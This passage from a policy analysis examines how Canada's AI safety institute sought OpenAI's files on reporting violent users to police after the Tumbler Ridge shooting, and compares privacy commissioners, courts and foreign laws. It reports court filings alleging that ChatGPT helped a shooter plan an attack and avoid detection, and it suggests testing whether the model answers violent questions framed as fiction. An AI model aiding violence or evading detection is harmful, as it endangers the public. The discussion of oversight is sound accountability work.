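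*Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked about safeguards on 10 November, Solomon described the institute's work on testing models and reporting incidents, and a future regulator with "teeth". His reported remarks did not mention the OpenAI review, which he had announced eight months earlier. On 8 December, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reported on new court filings that quote the chats and describe internal warnings at OpenAI. By then, the public had learned far more about what happened from a magazine and a court case than from the institute.

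Neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have disclosed which files OpenAI shared, who read them, or whether the institute completed its report. In July the institute's website (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*) listed one blog post, on how to report evaluations, and no report on OpenAI. A confidential report may exist, since Solomon asked for advice to his office and never clearly promised to publish it.

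### Where the review stalled

To use a disclosure, an institute must first receive it and eventually get a finding to someone who can act. On the public record, Canada's institute was still working on receiving disclosures at the end of April.

Canada was well placed for the last step, acting on the findings, which is often the weakest. The institute is part of the department that serves the minister, Solomon, and he had told the Senate that he would respond to its assessment. Germany's institute, by comparison, had not settled who would act on its findings. However, Canada's institute could not make OpenAI supply the material for the assessment.

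Reading the files should not have been too hard. The work requires skills in threat assessment, policing, psychology and statistics, and very little of it requires an expert in frontier models. Canada has many people with these skills. Senator Muggli told Solomon during the April session that thousands of Canadian teachers, mental health workers and police officers have trained to assess threats of violence among young people. A small institute could borrow a few of them.

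To judge the method, the institute would need numbers. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 belong to people who are really planning violence. These figures are invented, but they show why the threshold is a hard choice:

| Rule | Accounts reported to police | Real threats among them | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 5 of 20 | 45 |
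| Loose | 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 984 |

Under the loose rule, the police receive reports on 11 more dangerous people and 939 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it is as much a question for a government as for a company, and nobody can answer it without knowing roughly how many accounts fall into each group. O'Leary's letter contains no such figures.

Her claim that OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account is also weak evidence that the new rule works, because the company already knew how that case ended and almost any looser rule would catch it. A better test would use cases whose answers the company doesn't know. The institute could have specialists write 20 conversations that clearly should be reported to the police, mix them with harmless ones (such as a novelist's questions about guns), and ask OpenAI to put them all through its normal review. If the new process still missed one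 serious case in five, it would have only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of catching all 20.

OpenAI would have to agree to this test, but it would not have to reveal any algorithms or real users' messages. The institute could also have tested some of ChatGPT's safeguards without needing anyone's permission. An ordinary customer account is enough to check whether ChatGPT still answers a violent question when it is presented as fiction, although the model on sale in 2026 may differ from the one Van Rootselaar used.

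### Asking without the power to compel

Canada got some commitments by asking. OpenAI had already loosened its rule for reporting users before the February meeting, but afterwards it also promised to set up the police contact and recheck old cases. No Canadian law required this, but ministers could threaten the company, and Solomon had told it to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". A company may well be more willing to change its rules than to show an outsider how it applied the old ones.

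Solomon's plan to see OpenAI's files before regulating also weakened his position, because it gives a company that fears regulation a reason to delay handing them over. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI stalled on purpose. Its lawyers had a more ordinary reason for caution, since the victims' families were likely to sue and documents given to a government can end up in court.

The case is an imperfect guide to how developers would treat other requests. It concerned rules for reporting users to the police, not whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a power company. Files involving private conversations and a police investigation are harder to share than laboratory test results, so an institute asking for a biology evaluation might have an easier time. But four ministers attended the February meeting, and the chief executive took part in the next one. Few institutes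 will ever have that much political support for a request. Even with that pressure, and after eight deaths, there was no settled list of documents by the end of April, so a routine letter from a small institute will probably do worse.

### Bodies that can demand answers

Canada's privacy commissioners have had more success with OpenAI. On 6 May 2026 the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published the results of their joint investigation of the company. They found that it had collected too much personal information to train its models, including sensitive details about health, political views and children, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). They also found that it had launched ChatGPT without fully addressing privacy problems it knew about.

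The commissioners got OpenAI to commit to changes with deadlines. OpenAI had three months to warn users that it may review their chats and train models on them, and six months to make several other changes, such as testing whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children. It must report to the commissioners every quarter until it has met all the commitments. Nobody has published a comparable schedule for the promises OpenAI made after Tumbler Ridge.

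Federal privacy law lets Dufresne summon witnesses and demand records, which the AI safety institute cannot do. The commissioners may not have needed to use these powers, since OpenAI described the process as collaborative, but a company cooperates more readily when it knows it can be compelled. The commissioners could also judge OpenAI against an existing law, whereas no Canadian law set out when a chatbot company should call the police. Dufresne said this was a separate question that Parliament might have to address.

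The investigation Dufresne announced in April 2023 took just over three years, even with legal powers. OpenAI had retired the models that broke the rules by the time the findings came out. The institute has had nine months, so it is too early to conclude that it will never finish. But a minister deciding whether to regulate chatbots this year can't wait three years for advice.

Courts can also make companies hand over documents, at least for people who can afford to sue. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide in Montreal in 2025, has asked a California court to make OpenAI submit to independent safety audits. Her allegations have not yet been tested in court. A court-ordered audit would provide more access to the company than Canada's institute is publicly known to have obtained, but it would depend on Carrier winning her case.

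Korea's and Japan's AI laws both include duties to provide information. Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks and to submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can also demand material if it suspects a violation. Korea's institute might therefore get files it couldn't get by asking, if the ministry passes them on. Japan's law has no penalty for a company that refuses a request, so in practice Japan's position is closer to Canada's. Neither law would clearly cover a company's rules for reporting users to the police.

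Canada could combine the two kinds of body: the regulator planned under Bill C-34 could demand the files, and the institute could read them and advise on what they mean. The government would have to let the regulator demand documents and share them with the institute, and protect the developer's secrets at both bodies. Setting up the regulator would take 18 months, so it could not start work before mid-2028 even if Parliament passed the bill at the end of 2026.

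### What Canada could disclose

Solomon could clear up most of the uncertainty by releasing a single page that lists the kinds of documents the institute asked for, the date each arrived, and anything OpenAI refused to provide. He could also include who reviewed the material and whether the institute reached a conclusion. None of this would reveal an algorithm or a private conversation. If he does not release it, a senator could ask him for it, since he told the Senate in April that the assessment was coming.

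The remedy depends on the answers. If the institute got what it asked for, disagreed with OpenAI on some point, and shaped Bill C-34 as a result, then a small institute can do this work through cooperation alone, and Canada's main fault was secrecy. If the talks over scope never ended, Canada needs a legal power more than another C$50 million. The money would matter most if the institute received the files but nobody read them, or if nobody there knew how to judge a threshold for calling the police.

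The new regulator could later provide a cleaner comparison by using its legal powers to request the same files from OpenAI. If OpenAI delivered them in a few weeks, after the institute had spent months negotiating for them, it would be hard to blame the delay on the institute's size.
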